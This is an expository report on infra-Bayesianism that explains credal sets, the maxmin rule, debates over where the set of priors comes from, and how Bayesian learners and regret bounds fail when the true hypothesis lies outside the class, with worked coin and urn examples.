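# Partial hypotheses and non-realizability as the source of the prior set in infra-Bayesianism

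## Priors, hypothesis classes and the maxmin rule

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision in which an agent's hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, and the agent acts to do as well as possible in the worst case that a set allows. An old question in decision theory is what determines the set when an agent guards against the worst case in this way. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism to study artificial agents that learn, answer that each set represents a partial hypothesis, a statement that constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest open. Both the question and their answer rely on ideas from Bayesian learning and the theory of imprecise probability.

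### Complete models and their mixture

In ordinary Bayesian learning, a hypothesis is a complete probabilistic model, which gives a probability for every possible next observation after every history of earlier ones. If the agent also acts, the histories include its actions, and the hypothesis models the *environment*, which is whatever produces the agent's observations in response to its actions. The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives its next action after every history.

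Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about a coin. Under both, the tosses are independent, but the chance of heads is 3/4 under one and 1/4 under the other. These two hypotheses make up the agent's *hypothesis class*. Before the first toss, the agent gives each hypothesis probability 1/2, and this assignment is its *prior*. The average of the hypotheses, weighted by the prior, is the *mixture*. The agent uses it to predict the first toss, and the probability of heads is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2.

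Now the coin lands heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the observation, then rescales the products to sum to one. The products are 3/8 and 1/8, so the new probabilities, the *posterior*, are 3/4 and 1/4. The mixture's prediction for the second toss rises to 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. After a second head, the posterior is 9/10 and 1/10, and the prediction is 7/10. Each head multiplies the odds for the first hypothesis by three and each tail divides them by three, so the posterior depends only on how many more heads than tails have come up, and a lead of five heads gives odds of 243 to 1.

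Any prior over distributions averages out to a single distribution, a complete model that assigns a definite probability to every possible observation. Kosoy stressed in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that such a prior therefore adds nothing that a single distribution could not express.

*Regret* measures what the agent loses by having to learn. For repeated choices, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) defines expected regret as the expected total reward of an agent that knew the environment from the start, minus the expected total reward of the learner. Suppose the two-hypothesis agent earns 1 for each toss it guesses correctly, and the true chance of heads is 3/4. An agent that knew this would always guess heads and earn an expected 3/4 per toss. The learner guesses the first toss blindly, for an expected 1/2, so its regret is 1/4. On the second toss it guesses the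 face it has just seen, which is right with probability 5/8, and this adds 1/8 to its regret. If it keeps guessing whichever face has come up more often, and breaks ties at random, its expected regret over an endless run of tosses is exactly 1, so not knowing the coin's bias loses it one correct guess on average.

### When the class leaves out the truth

The learner does so well because one of its two hypotheses is true. Learning theorists call this the *realizable* setting. Brittany Gelb's introductory post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, states this condition in terms of the prior: a prior over a countable class has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero.

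If the coin is fair, or if it alternates between heads and tails, then neither hypothesis describes it and the setting is *non-realizable*. The agent cannot detect this from its update procedure, because multiplying its prior by the likelihoods and rescaling still gives a posterior that sums to one. But the calculation of its regret no longer applies.

Enlarging the hypothesis class helps only up to a point. Gelb's post explains that the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory rule out an agent that treats every environment as possible, so a learner has to start from a smaller class. The difficulty is worse for an agent in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that simulating the world would take far more computation than the agent has, and that a hypothesis class with room for the exact laws of physics would be too big to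 handle.

### Knightian uncertainty and credal sets

An agent may also be able to list the possibilities but have no grounds for weighting them. Suppose the agent knows that an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and that at most 25 are red, but knows nothing else about the contents. The urn then has 26 possible compositions, and the probability that a ball drawn at random is red is k/100, where k is the number of red balls and can be any whole number from 0 to 25.

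A Bayesian would put a prior on the 26 compositions. An even prior gives red a probability of 1/8, but the agent has no evidence for an even prior. Whoever filled the urn may have used any method, and may have put in exactly 25 red balls because he meant to offer bets on black. Uncertainty to which the agent assigns no single probability is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote of "unmeasurable uncertainty" in 1921. Economists also call it "ambiguity", as in Gilboa and Marinacci's *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2011), which surveys beliefs that no Bayesian prior can quantify.

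Holding a probability with little confidence is different from having no probability, since an agent that is unsure of its 1/8 can still bet on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difference with two coins. The first is fair, and a hundred tosses have supported this. The agent has no information about the second. If the agent must use a single distribution, symmetry leads it to assign heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, which hides the difference in evidence. If it can use a set of distributions, it can assign heads the single value 1/2 for the first coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the second.

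The sets in question are *credal sets*: nonempty, closed, convex sets of probability distributions. With only two colours a distribution comes down to one number, so a credal set is an interval, and the one for the urn is

$$C = \{P : 0 \le P(\text{red}) \le 1/4\}.$$

A set is *closed* if it contains its own boundary. If the set were not closed, there might be no worst case. For example, if it held every value above 0 up to 1/4, but not 0 itself, a bet on red would have expected payoffs arbitrarily close to zero but no lowest one.

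*Convex* means that the set contains every mixture of its members. In the urn example, this includes distributions that no single composition produces. A probability of 0.123 for red, for instance, is right if someone chose at random between an urn with 12 red balls and an urn with 13, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. An agent with no view about how the composition came about has no reason to exclude such a choice. Kosoy also justifies convexity by noting that the extra members change nothing for an agent concerned with worst cases. The expected reward of an act under a mixture is an average of its expected rewards under the distributions being mixed, so it is never below the lowest of them. Any set of distributions therefore has the same worst case, for every act, as the smallest closed convex set containing it.

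This convenience limits what the agent can express. Suppose it learns that the urn holds either at most 25 red balls or at least 75. The smallest convex set containing both intervals is the whole range from 0 to 1, so for bets on a single draw, a worst-case agent would treat this urn exactly like one it knew nothing about.

### The maxmin rule

Given a set of acts $A$ and a credal set $C$, the maxmin rule selects an act that achieves

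$$\max_{a \in A} \; \min_{P \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_P[u(a)],$$

where $u(a)$ is the reward from act $a$, which depends on how the world turns out, and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the expectation under the distribution $P$. The formula works from the inside out. For each act, find the distribution in $C$ under which its expected reward is lowest; then choose the act for which this lowest value is highest. The set $C$ is the agent's *prior set*. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its standard axioms in 1989.

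Suppose a ticket costs 60 dollars and pays 100 if the ball from the urn is black. Buying it brings a gain of 40 if the ball is black and a loss of 60 if it is red. Write $q$ for the probability of red. The expected gain is $40(1-q) - 60q = 40 - 100q$, which is lowest at the largest allowed value, $q = 1/4$, where it equals 15. Declining brings 0 under every distribution, so the agent buys. At a price of $p$ dollars the lowest expected gain is $75 - p$, so the agent would pay at most 75 dollars.

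A ticket that pays 100 dollars on red has its lowest expected payoff, zero, at $q = 0$, so the agent would not buy it at any positive price. The worst cases for the two tickets are at opposite ends of the interval. The worst distribution therefore depends on the act, and a maxmin agent does not maximize against one fixed, pessimistic distribution.

In Kosoy's general case, the probability of red lies between $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$, so the ticket on red is worth $100\,q_{\min}$ and the ticket on black is worth $100(1 - q_{\max})$. The two values would add up to 100 under any single distribution, but for the urn they add up to 75. The difference of 25 is 100 times the width of the interval.

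The agent's buying and selling prices also differ. If it sells the ticket on red, it must pay out 100 dollars when red comes up. Its worst case is now $q = 1/4$, so it asks for at least 25 dollars. At prices between 0 and 25 it will neither buy nor sell, whereas a Bayesian with the even prior would buy below 12.50 and sell above it. An agent with a single probability always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this against single probabilities, because an agent that genuinely suspends judgement should be willing to decline both sides.

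Unlike a Bayesian, a maxmin agent can do strictly better by randomizing. Suppose the agent names a colour, free of charge, and wins 100 dollars if a ball of that colour is drawn from an urn of wholly unknown composition. Naming either colour with certainty guarantees an expected payoff of only 0. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, its expected payoff is $50q + 50(1-q) = 50$, whatever the proportion $q$ of the first colour. Kosoy points out that this is mathematically a two-player zero-sum game, although here the opponent only represents caution about the Knightian part of the uncertainty.

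Only uncertainty without probabilities calls for a worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small learning agent that averages where it has weights and takes the worst case where it has none. In the urn example, suppose the draw may come from the familiar urn or from a second one with exactly 50 red balls. If a fair coin decides which, the agent averages, the probability of red lies between 1/4 and 3/8, and the ticket on black is worth 62.50. If the agent has no probability for which urn it faces, it must allow for both, so the interval widens to between 0 and 1/2 and the same ticket is worth 50.

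Some of the literature uses losses instead of rewards. The agent then chooses the act whose highest expected loss is lowest, and the rule is called *minimax*. A loss is a reward with its sign reversed, so minimax and maxmin pick the same acts. The rest of this report uses rewards and maxmin.

### Partial hypotheses

The fact that at most 25 of the balls are red was enough to determine the prior set for the urn. The agent needed no opinion about which composition was more likely.

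In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gave the example of a hypothesis that every second bit in an infinite sequence is 0, with no claim about the other bits. This *partial hypothesis* corresponds to the set of all distributions over sequences that give probability 1 to every second bit being 0. Under one distribution in the set, the remaining bits are fair coin tosses; under another, they are all 1; under a third, they are the binary digits of pi. Any mixture of distributions in the set also gives probability 1 to every second bit being 0, so the set is convex. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) calls a convex set of this sort an incomplete model and describes it as a hybrid of probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty. For an agent that acts, the counterpart is a *law*, which assigns a credal set to each policy the agent might follow.

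## Where decision theorists get the set of priors, and the charge that it is arbitrary

Statisticians had worst-case rules long before anyone proposed partial hypotheses as the source of the prior set. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Abraham Wald considered an experimenter who knows that the data come from some distribution in a given class but has no prior over the class. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) point out in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* that Wald thought minimax a generally reasonable solution for this experimenter. The prior set is then the whole class, which contains every distribution the experimenter has not excluded.

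Suppose a statistician will see 100 tosses of a coin and must then estimate its chance of heads, with squared error as the loss. She assumes the tosses are independent but excludes no bias, so her set contains every chance of heads from 0 to 1. The minimax rule is to count the heads, add 5 and divide by 110. Its expected loss is 1/484 whatever the bias, whereas the plain frequency of heads has an expected loss of 1/400 if the coin is fair. If she could exclude every bias above 1/2, she could guarantee a lower expected loss. The loss she can guarantee therefore depends on her set, but she can explain where the set came from.

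### Reading a set off preferences

Gilboa and Schmeidler started from a person's preferences among acts, rather than from a set of priors, and asked when those preferences amount to maxmin expected utility over some such set.

Their motive was a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. A winning bet pays 100 dollars. Many people do not care which colour they bet on, yet they prefer a bet on urn A to a bet on urn B. No single probability fits these preferences, because the chances of black and red in urn B add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. A set of probabilities can fit them. For example, if the chance of black in urn B may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on urn B has a worst-case expected value of 40 dollars, compared with 50 for a bet on urn A.

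Four of the six axioms are standard: the preferences form a complete and transitive ranking, they are continuous, an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the person is not indifferent among all acts. The set of priors comes mainly from the other two axioms.

*Uncertainty aversion* requires someone who is indifferent between two acts to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. The maxmin agent hedged with such a mixture earlier when it chose the colour by a coin toss.

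Under *certainty independence*, a person prefers $f$ to $g$ if and only if she prefers a mixture of $f$ with a constant act, which gives the same prize or lottery in every state, to the same mixture of $g$. The classical independence axiom imposes this condition on mixtures with any third act. Someone indifferent between black and red could then gain nothing by mixing them, which rules out a preference for hedging. Certainty independence allows that preference because a constant act cannot hedge anything.

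In the form that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, the theorem shows that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a nonempty, closed, convex set $C$ of distributions such that the person weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ if and only if

$$\min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)].$$

The set $C$ is also unique. Suppose two different sets both fitted the preferences, and one contained a distribution $P$ that the other lacked. Because the other set is closed and convex, some act has a lower expected utility under $P$ than under any member of that set. The two sets therefore give the act different worst-case values, and they imply opposite rankings of the act and some constant prize. The person's preference between the act and that prize can fit only one of the sets.

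In simple cases, a few prices are enough to find the set. If a person values money linearly, the most she would pay for a ticket on each colour determines the two ends of her interval.

This procedure measures a set that someone already has, and doesn't help a person who has yet to form one. This is because the theorem is an equivalence, so maxmin over *any* nonempty, closed, convex set satisfies the first five axioms, and the sixth requires only that the person prefer some option to another. Take a bet that costs 0.40 and pays 1 if it wins. If the probability of winning lies in [0.45, 0.55], the worst expected gain is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, and a maxmin agent accepts. If the interval is [0.35, 0.65], the worst case is an expected loss of 0.05, and the agent declines. Both intervals have their midpoint at 1/2, and both agents satisfy every axiom. How pessimistic the maxmin rule is therefore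 depends on the set, which the axioms don't determine, though critics often call the rule itself too pessimistic.

### Why not include everything?

One might follow Wald and include every distribution that the evidence leaves open. The trouble with this appears when the agent tries to learn.

Return to the coin whose chance of heads is either 3/4 or 1/4, and let $x$ be the prior probability of the first hypothesis. Suppose some evidence has probability $\ell_1$ under the first hypothesis and $\ell_2$ under the second, with neither equal to zero. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

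$$x' = \frac{\ell_1 x}{\ell_1 x + \ell_2 (1-x)}.$$

An agent with no view about $x$ lets it range over the whole interval from 0 to 1 and updates each value separately. The right-hand side is 0 when $x = 0$, 1 when $x = 1$, and continuous in between, so $x'$ also takes every value from 0 to 1 and the agent's interval is unchanged. The set includes a prior with odds of 243 to 1 against the first hypothesis, which five more heads than tails would only bring to even odds, and it includes far more sceptical priors too.

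Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem back at least to Isaac Levi in 1980 and reports differing responses to it. The statistician Peter Walley was not troubled by it, because he thought little could be expected from an empty prior state, and he noted that sets close to the maximal one can still lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard concluded instead that the maximal set is never a legitimate state of belief.

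Excluding extreme probabilities is not enough to prevent belief inertia. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder considers a coin that might have any bias, and the set of all priors over the bias that meet two conditions. Each prior must give heads on the first toss a probability inside a fixed interval, say from 0.2 to 0.8, and must give some weight to every range of biases. Vallinder proves that after any finite run of tosses, the agent's probabilities for heads on the next toss still cover the whole original interval.

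The proof uses Beta distributions, a standard family of priors for a coin. A Beta prior with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives heads a probability of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and it responds to data as though the agent had already seen $\alpha$ heads and $\beta$ tails. With $\alpha = 250$ and $\beta = 750$, the probability of heads starts at 0.25. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, it rises only to 330/1100, or 0.3. For any value in the interval and any data, some Beta prior with large enough parameters gives heads that probability after updating.

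Vallinder suggests that learning becomes possible if the set keeps only Beta priors whose two parameters stay within some fixed ratio of each other, but this restriction is not enough. The stubborn prior above has parameters in the ratio 1 to 3, and multiplying both by a thousand makes evidence shift it far more slowly without changing the ratio. Limiting the sum $\alpha + \beta$, which is the number of imaginary tosses, does help.

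Suppose the sum is fixed at $s$ and the agent sees five heads in ten tosses. Its probabilities for another head range from $5/(10+s)$ to $(5+s)/(10+s)$. With $s = 2$ that is roughly 0.42 to 0.58, and the agent accepts the bet that costs 0.40. With $s = 20$ the interval is 0.17 to 0.83, and it declines. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses the lower end is above 0.49 in both cases, so enough data will settle whether to take this bet. After only ten tosses the decision depends on $s$, and nothing else the agent has observed settles it.

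This is a problem for anyone who adopts sets because a single prior goes beyond what the evidence supports, since a set narrow enough to learn from does too. Vallinder concludes that the most promising options are to concede that the choice of set is largely subjective or to add structure to the theory, for instance by weighting the priors in the set and letting the weights change with the data.

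Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, instead proposes to solve the problem of inertia with constraints on the set as a whole, while Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not arise for a large class of sets. Castro and Hart (2019), in *The imprecise impermissivist's dilemma*, attack the idea behind the maximal set. They deny that, when several attitudes to a proposition all seem reasonable, rationality requires the one broad attitude that encompasses them all.

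Wald's statistician excluded no bias, yet her estimate follows the data. She escapes inertia partly because she fixes her whole rule before the first toss and evaluates it against each bias, instead of updating a set and then looking for the worst case. But she also assumes that the tosses are independent and the bias constant. Without that assumption, her set contains every distribution over sequences. For any record of past tosses, it then includes one distribution under which the next toss is certain to be heads and another under which it is certain to be tails, so no rule can guarantee a better prediction than 1/2. Her learning therefore also depends on a substantive assumption about how the tosses are connected.

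### The objection among economists

Economists had to choose a set when they applied maxmin to monetary policy. Sims's 2001 paper *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* examined studies that protected a central bank against errors in its model of the economy. These studies took the worst case over the coefficients of equations that hold approximately near a steady state. Sims thought that other unknowns mattered much more, such as whether inflation has lasting effects on output and whether a deflationary spiral could escape the central bank's control. The models left out the danger of such a spiral because they ignored the zero floor on interest rates and the role of fiscal policy.

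Sims's complaint is thus narrower than the charge that every set is arbitrary. He objected that the set in these applications consisted of "technically convenient" departures from a central model, and that calling this robustness could distract policymakers from the departures that were hard to model. He did not recommend a better set. He thought maxmin could be used to generate a prior, which a decision maker should inspect and discard if it makes no sense. He rejected maxmin as a rule for making decisions, partly because an agent that applies it afresh to each choice in a sequence can accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

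Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, make a broader attack, of which the source of the set is only one part. They state the charge most plainly in a draft of the article, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), where they object that ever more permissive axioms weaken a modelling discipline that was already modest. Two people with the same information may act differently, and the theory can explain this only by taste, without accounting for where their beliefs come from.

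Most of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument concerns updating. In their example, an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions, so the prior probability of red ranges from 0 to 2/3. Suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates every prior, the probability of red still ranges from 0 to 2/3, and this can lead a maxmin agent to abandon a plan it preferred before learning anything. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a rule that prevents such reversals by first deleting the priors that cause them. Here those are the priors that give red less than 1/6, and without them the updated range is 1/3 to 2/3. But whether the agent deletes them depends on whether it paid a certain cost earlier, which has no bearing on the ball's colour. The resulting set reflects the agent's plans as well as its evidence, so Al-Najjar and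 Weinstein refuse to call it a belief.

*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* replies that many of these arguments do not apply to more recent models of ambiguity. The critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), concede in *Rejoinder*, their response to commentators, that Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. Savage's axioms for expected utility, like the maxmin axioms, give a prior to anyone whose preferences already satisfy them.

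The two cases still differ as evidence accumulates. Vallinder observes that any single Beta prior will eventually approach the true bias, however slowly it updates, whereas the set of all such priors never narrows. The effect of a Bayesian's arbitrary choice of prior therefore tends to disappear if the truth lies within the hypothesis class, but the effect of an arbitrary choice of set may persist.

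### Sets built around a reference model

Decision theorists have tried to constrain the choice of priors. In an early proposal from 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin rate the reliability of each distribution and take the worst case over those that pass a threshold. An agent who knows that two tennis players are evenly matched would rate only distributions near 1/2 as reliable, while one who has never heard of the players would keep a wide range. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Gärdenfors and Sahlin wrote little about how to measure reliability, and the threshold varies with the circumstances.

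More often the set surrounds a single reference model $P_0$, the agent's best guess. The simplest version, which Peter Huber developed for robust statistics in the 1960s, is the *contamination neighbourhood*

$$C_\varepsilon = \{(1-\varepsilon)P_0 + \varepsilon Q : Q \text{ any distribution}\}.$$

The reference model $P_0$ holds with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and anything may happen with probability $\varepsilon$. The worst-case value of an act is $1-\varepsilon$ times its expected reward under $P_0$, plus $\varepsilon$ times the lowest reward it could bring. If $P_0$ gives the bet that costs 0.40 an even chance, the probability of winning ranges over [0.45, 0.55] when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and over [0.35, 0.65] when $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The agent accepts the bet if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.2. A statistician who has audited her records may know roughly what share of them is corrupt, which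 gives $\varepsilon$ a meaning outside the theory, but it usually has no such meaning for a single bet.

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, whose work on monetary policy was among Sims's targets, measure distance from the reference model by *relative entropy*:

$$R(Q \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_{\omega} Q(\omega) \log \frac{Q(\omega)}{P_0(\omega)}.$$

This is the average, under $Q$, of the log-likelihood ratio in favour of $Q$ over $P_0$, so it measures how fast evidence against the reference model accumulates when the data come from $Q$. The prior set contains every $Q$ whose relative entropy is below some limit. To choose the limit, Hansen and Sargent ask how easily a statistician could tell the worst model in the set from the reference model with the data at hand. They measure this by the *detection-error probability*, the average chance that a likelihood-ratio test picks the wrong one of the two.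 If it is high, the data can hardly separate the models, so it makes sense to guard against both.

Suppose the reference model treats a coin as fair, and the agent has 100 tosses and wants protection against every bias that the test would confuse with fairness at least 20% of the time. The lower end of the interval is then about 0.42, so the agent accepts a bet on heads at 0.40. With a 10% threshold, the lower end drops to about 0.37 and the agent declines the bet. With 400 tosses, the agent accepts even at the 10% threshold, because the lower end is about 0.44.

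This is better than choosing a radius directly, because people can reason about error rates and the set shrinks as the sample grows. But the percentage is still a convention, and the calibration does not test whether the reference model is any good. Also, if $P_0$ gives some event probability zero, any distribution that gives it positive probability has infinite relative entropy with respect to $P_0$, so no finite radius includes that distribution. A modeller whose reference model rules out a deflationary spiral therefore cannot allow for one by increasing the radius, but could by using a contamination neighbourhood.

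### Information in the form of a set

In other theories, the decision maker is told that the true distribution lies in a certain set, as with the urn that holds at most 25 red balls. These theories describe her preferences over pairs of an act and a body of information. Under suitable axioms, she still applies maxmin, but over a set that she selects from the one she was given. How much of it she keeps reflects her attitude to imprecise information. Suppose the chance of winning is known only to lie in [0.35, 0.65]. A fully cautious agent keeps the whole interval and declines the bet at 0.40. An agent who shrinks the interval around its midpoint to a third of its width, [0.45, 0.55], accepts.

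This separates what the agent knows from its attitude toward not knowing more, which the Gilboa–Schmeidler set combines. If the agent keeps every prior its information allows, the set doesn't depend on the agent's taste. The approach works when the information already comes as a set, so a learner that has only a stream of observations must first find a way to turn them into one.

### Models that the agent admits are wrong

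More recent work drops the assumption that the truth is in the set at all. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci start from a collection $M$ of *structured models*, which the agent takes seriously for scientific reasons but regards as simplifications. It evaluates an act $f$ by

$$\min_{P} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] + \lambda \min_{Q \in M} R(P \,\|\, Q) \right\}.$$

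The outer minimum runs over all distributions, including those outside $M$. An imagined adversary may pick any of them, but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance from the nearest structured model. The parameter $\lambda$ scales this penalty. When $\lambda$ is very large, the adversary stays inside $M$ and the rule becomes ordinary maxmin over $M$. A small $\lambda$ means that the agent puts little trust in its models.

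Suppose the structured models give the bet at 0.40 a chance of winning between 0.45 and 0.55. An agent using ordinary maxmin accepts the bet, as before. Under the new criterion, the agent accepts only if $\lambda$ is above about 2.4, because at lower values the penalty is too small to keep the adversary from pushing the chance of winning far enough below 0.45 to make the agent refuse. Two agents with the same structured models may therefore disagree about the bet if they use different values of $\lambda$.

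In Giacomo Lanzani's model, experience sets this parameter. The agent has a prior over its structured models and fears that the true one is missing. This fear subsides if the models explain past observations well and grows if they leave much unexplained. In the long run the agent may come to act like an expected-utility maximizer, a maxmin agent or something in between, depending on whether its models are in fact wrong and how quickly it loses patience with evidence they do not explain. Data thus replace some of the judgement that earlier theories required, but the agent still has to supply its own list of models and degree of patience.

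## What Bayesian learning loses when the truth is outside the hypothesis class

Lanzani's agent is concerned that its list of models may omit the true one. How much a Bayesian learner loses from such an omission depends on the guarantees it has when the true model is on the list.

### What a grain of truth guarantees

Suppose a prior gives the true hypothesis $\mu$ a weight $w > 0$. Then $w\mu$ is one term of the mixture $\xi$, and the other terms are never negative, so for every sequence of observations

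$$\xi(x_1 \dots x_n) \;\ge\; w\,\mu(x_1 \dots x_n).$$

The mixture is said to *dominate* the truth by the factor $w$. It can underrate what actually happens, but only by that factor.

This limits the learner's *log loss*. A forecaster that gave probability $p$ to what then happened incurs a loss of $-\ln p$. The probabilities of successive observations multiply, so the losses add up, and the mixture's total after $n$ observations is $-\ln \xi(x_1 \dots x_n)$. Its excess over the loss of a forecaster that knew the truth is

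$$\ln \frac{\mu(x_1 \dots x_n)}{\xi(x_1 \dots x_n)} \;\le\; \ln \frac{1}{w}.$$

For the learner that gave each of two coin hypotheses a probability of 1/2, the bound is ln 2, or about 0.69, for any number of tosses. If the chance of heads is 3/4 and the first two tosses are heads, the excess is 0.41 after one toss and 0.59 after two. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $\mu/\xi$ equals the posterior probability of the true hypothesis divided by its prior probability. The posterior cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 2 and the excess cannot exceed ln 2.

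The total expected excess loss is at most ln(1/*w*) however long the run, so the excess must be small on most tosses. On each toss, it is at least twice the squared gap between the mixture's probability of heads and the true one. A gap of more than 0.1 therefore adds more than 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of tosses with such a gap is at most ln(1/*w*)/0.02. That is about 35 tosses for a prior weight *w* of 1/2, and about 690 for a weight of one in a million.

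David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962, the theorem on *merging of opinions*. It requires the mixture to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the truth, which dominance ensures. Then, with probability 1, the learner's forecast for the whole remaining future converges to the true one, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero. For an agent that acts, as Gelb's post points out, this holds only along the path its own policy takes. The agent may stay wrong forever about actions it never tries.

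### Forecasts without the grain

If the truth $\mu$ has no weight in the prior, ln(1/*w*) is infinite and the bound on the mixture's excess loss over $\mu$ is vacuous. But the derivation never used the fact that $\mu$ was true, so on any sequence, the mixture's log loss still exceeds that of each hypothesis in the class by at most the log of one over that hypothesis's weight. The learner therefore predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis in its class, but that hypothesis may predict badly.

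Gelb uses Laplace's rule of succession to show how much this can matter. A learner follows this rule if it assumes that the tosses of a coin are independent with a constant bias, and starts with a uniform prior over all biases. After $h$ heads in $N$ tosses, it assigns probability $(h+1)/(N+2)$ to heads on the next toss. In Gelb's example, the coin produces 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before.

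| Tosses so far | Run just ended | Probability given to the same face again | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 head | 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 2 tails | 3/5 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 4 heads | 2/3 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 8 tails | 11/17 ≈ 0.65 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 16 heads | 2/3 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 32 tails | 43/65 ≈ 0.66 | 64 heads |

At the end of every run, the rule assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the face that never appears in the next run. It returns to even odds only after roughly a third of that run. Since the runs keep doubling in length, each period in which the rule favors the wrong face lasts about twice as long as the last.

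The learner also grows more confident throughout. After 1,023 tosses, its posterior is centred on a one-third chance of heads, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. After the next run of 1,024 heads, it is centred on two-thirds, more than twenty of the earlier standard deviations away. Its total log loss after 1,023 tosses is about 654, not far below the 709 of a forecaster that always assigns probability 1/2 to heads. A forecaster that always assigned probability 0.9 to a repeat of the last face would have lost only about 128.

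If the coin instead alternates strictly between heads and tails, Laplace's rule settles on 1/2. Gelb considers this a reasonable approximation because no constant bias fits the sequence better. That is fair for log loss, but a learner that acts on these forecasts can still do badly. Suppose it scores 1 for each correct guess, guesses the likelier face and breaks ties at random. Each time heads is one ahead, it guesses heads and the coin lands tails. When the counts are level, it is right half the time. Overall it is right on a quarter of the tosses, half as often as someone who always guesses heads. On the doubling runs, where the forecasts never settle, the same learner is right about two-thirds of the time. The quality of the guesses therefore doesn't always match the quality of the forecasts, because a tiny error in a probability close to 1/2 can decide the guess.

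### Low regret in every hypothesis, failure outside them

An agent's regret bound has the same weakness, as David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) shows with a simple decision. On every turn, action X earns a reward of 1 and action Y earns 0, whatever the agent observes, so the agent should always play X. Each observation is 0 or 1, and the agent's hypothesis class consists of *bandits*, environments in which the chance of each observation depends only on the action taken on that turn.

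Suppose a policy plays Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and switches permanently to X the first time they don't. In a bandit whose observations are fair coin tosses, it plays Y for an expected 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 turns. The expected number is at most about 2.2 in any bandit. Over a long life, the regret per turn is therefore negligible in every environment the agent considers possible, so the policy learns the class by the usual standard. But in an environment outside the class where the observations always follow the pattern, the policy plays Y forever and earns nothing.

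Adding a little noise to the environment does not solve the agent's problem, because a looser version of the policy plays Y whenever the history has nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s and few repeats, and such histories are still very improbable in a bandit.

Matolcsi extends the class to environments with finitely many hidden states, which include the alternating sequence, and then finds another regular sequence, from number theory, on which a policy can fail in the same way. Such a sequence exists for any countable class whose hypotheses all have positive weight. It can be built by choosing, at each step, the observation to which the mixture gives the lower probability if the agent has always played Y. Each choice has probability at most 1/2, so the mixture gives the first $n$ observations a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, and by the dominance inequality a hypothesis of weight $w$ gives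 them at most $2^{-n}/w$. A policy that plays Y only while the observations follow this sequence will therefore play it at most $2/w$ times in expectation under that hypothesis. Its regret is bounded in every environment in the class, but it fails for ever on the sequence. For the learner with two coin hypotheses, the construction produces the alternating sequence if ties go to heads. Adding the new sequence to the class changes the mixture, and the construction then produces a different sequence.

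Matolcsi concedes that his policy looks contrived, since it is hard to see why training would produce an agent with that defect. His example shows only that low regret inside a class does not guarantee good behaviour outside it. A stronger requirement is that the policy have the highest expected reward under the prior. This *Bayes-optimal* policy avoids the failure if actions do not affect observations under any hypothesis, and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence nonzero probability. Playing X instead of Y could then only raise its expected reward.

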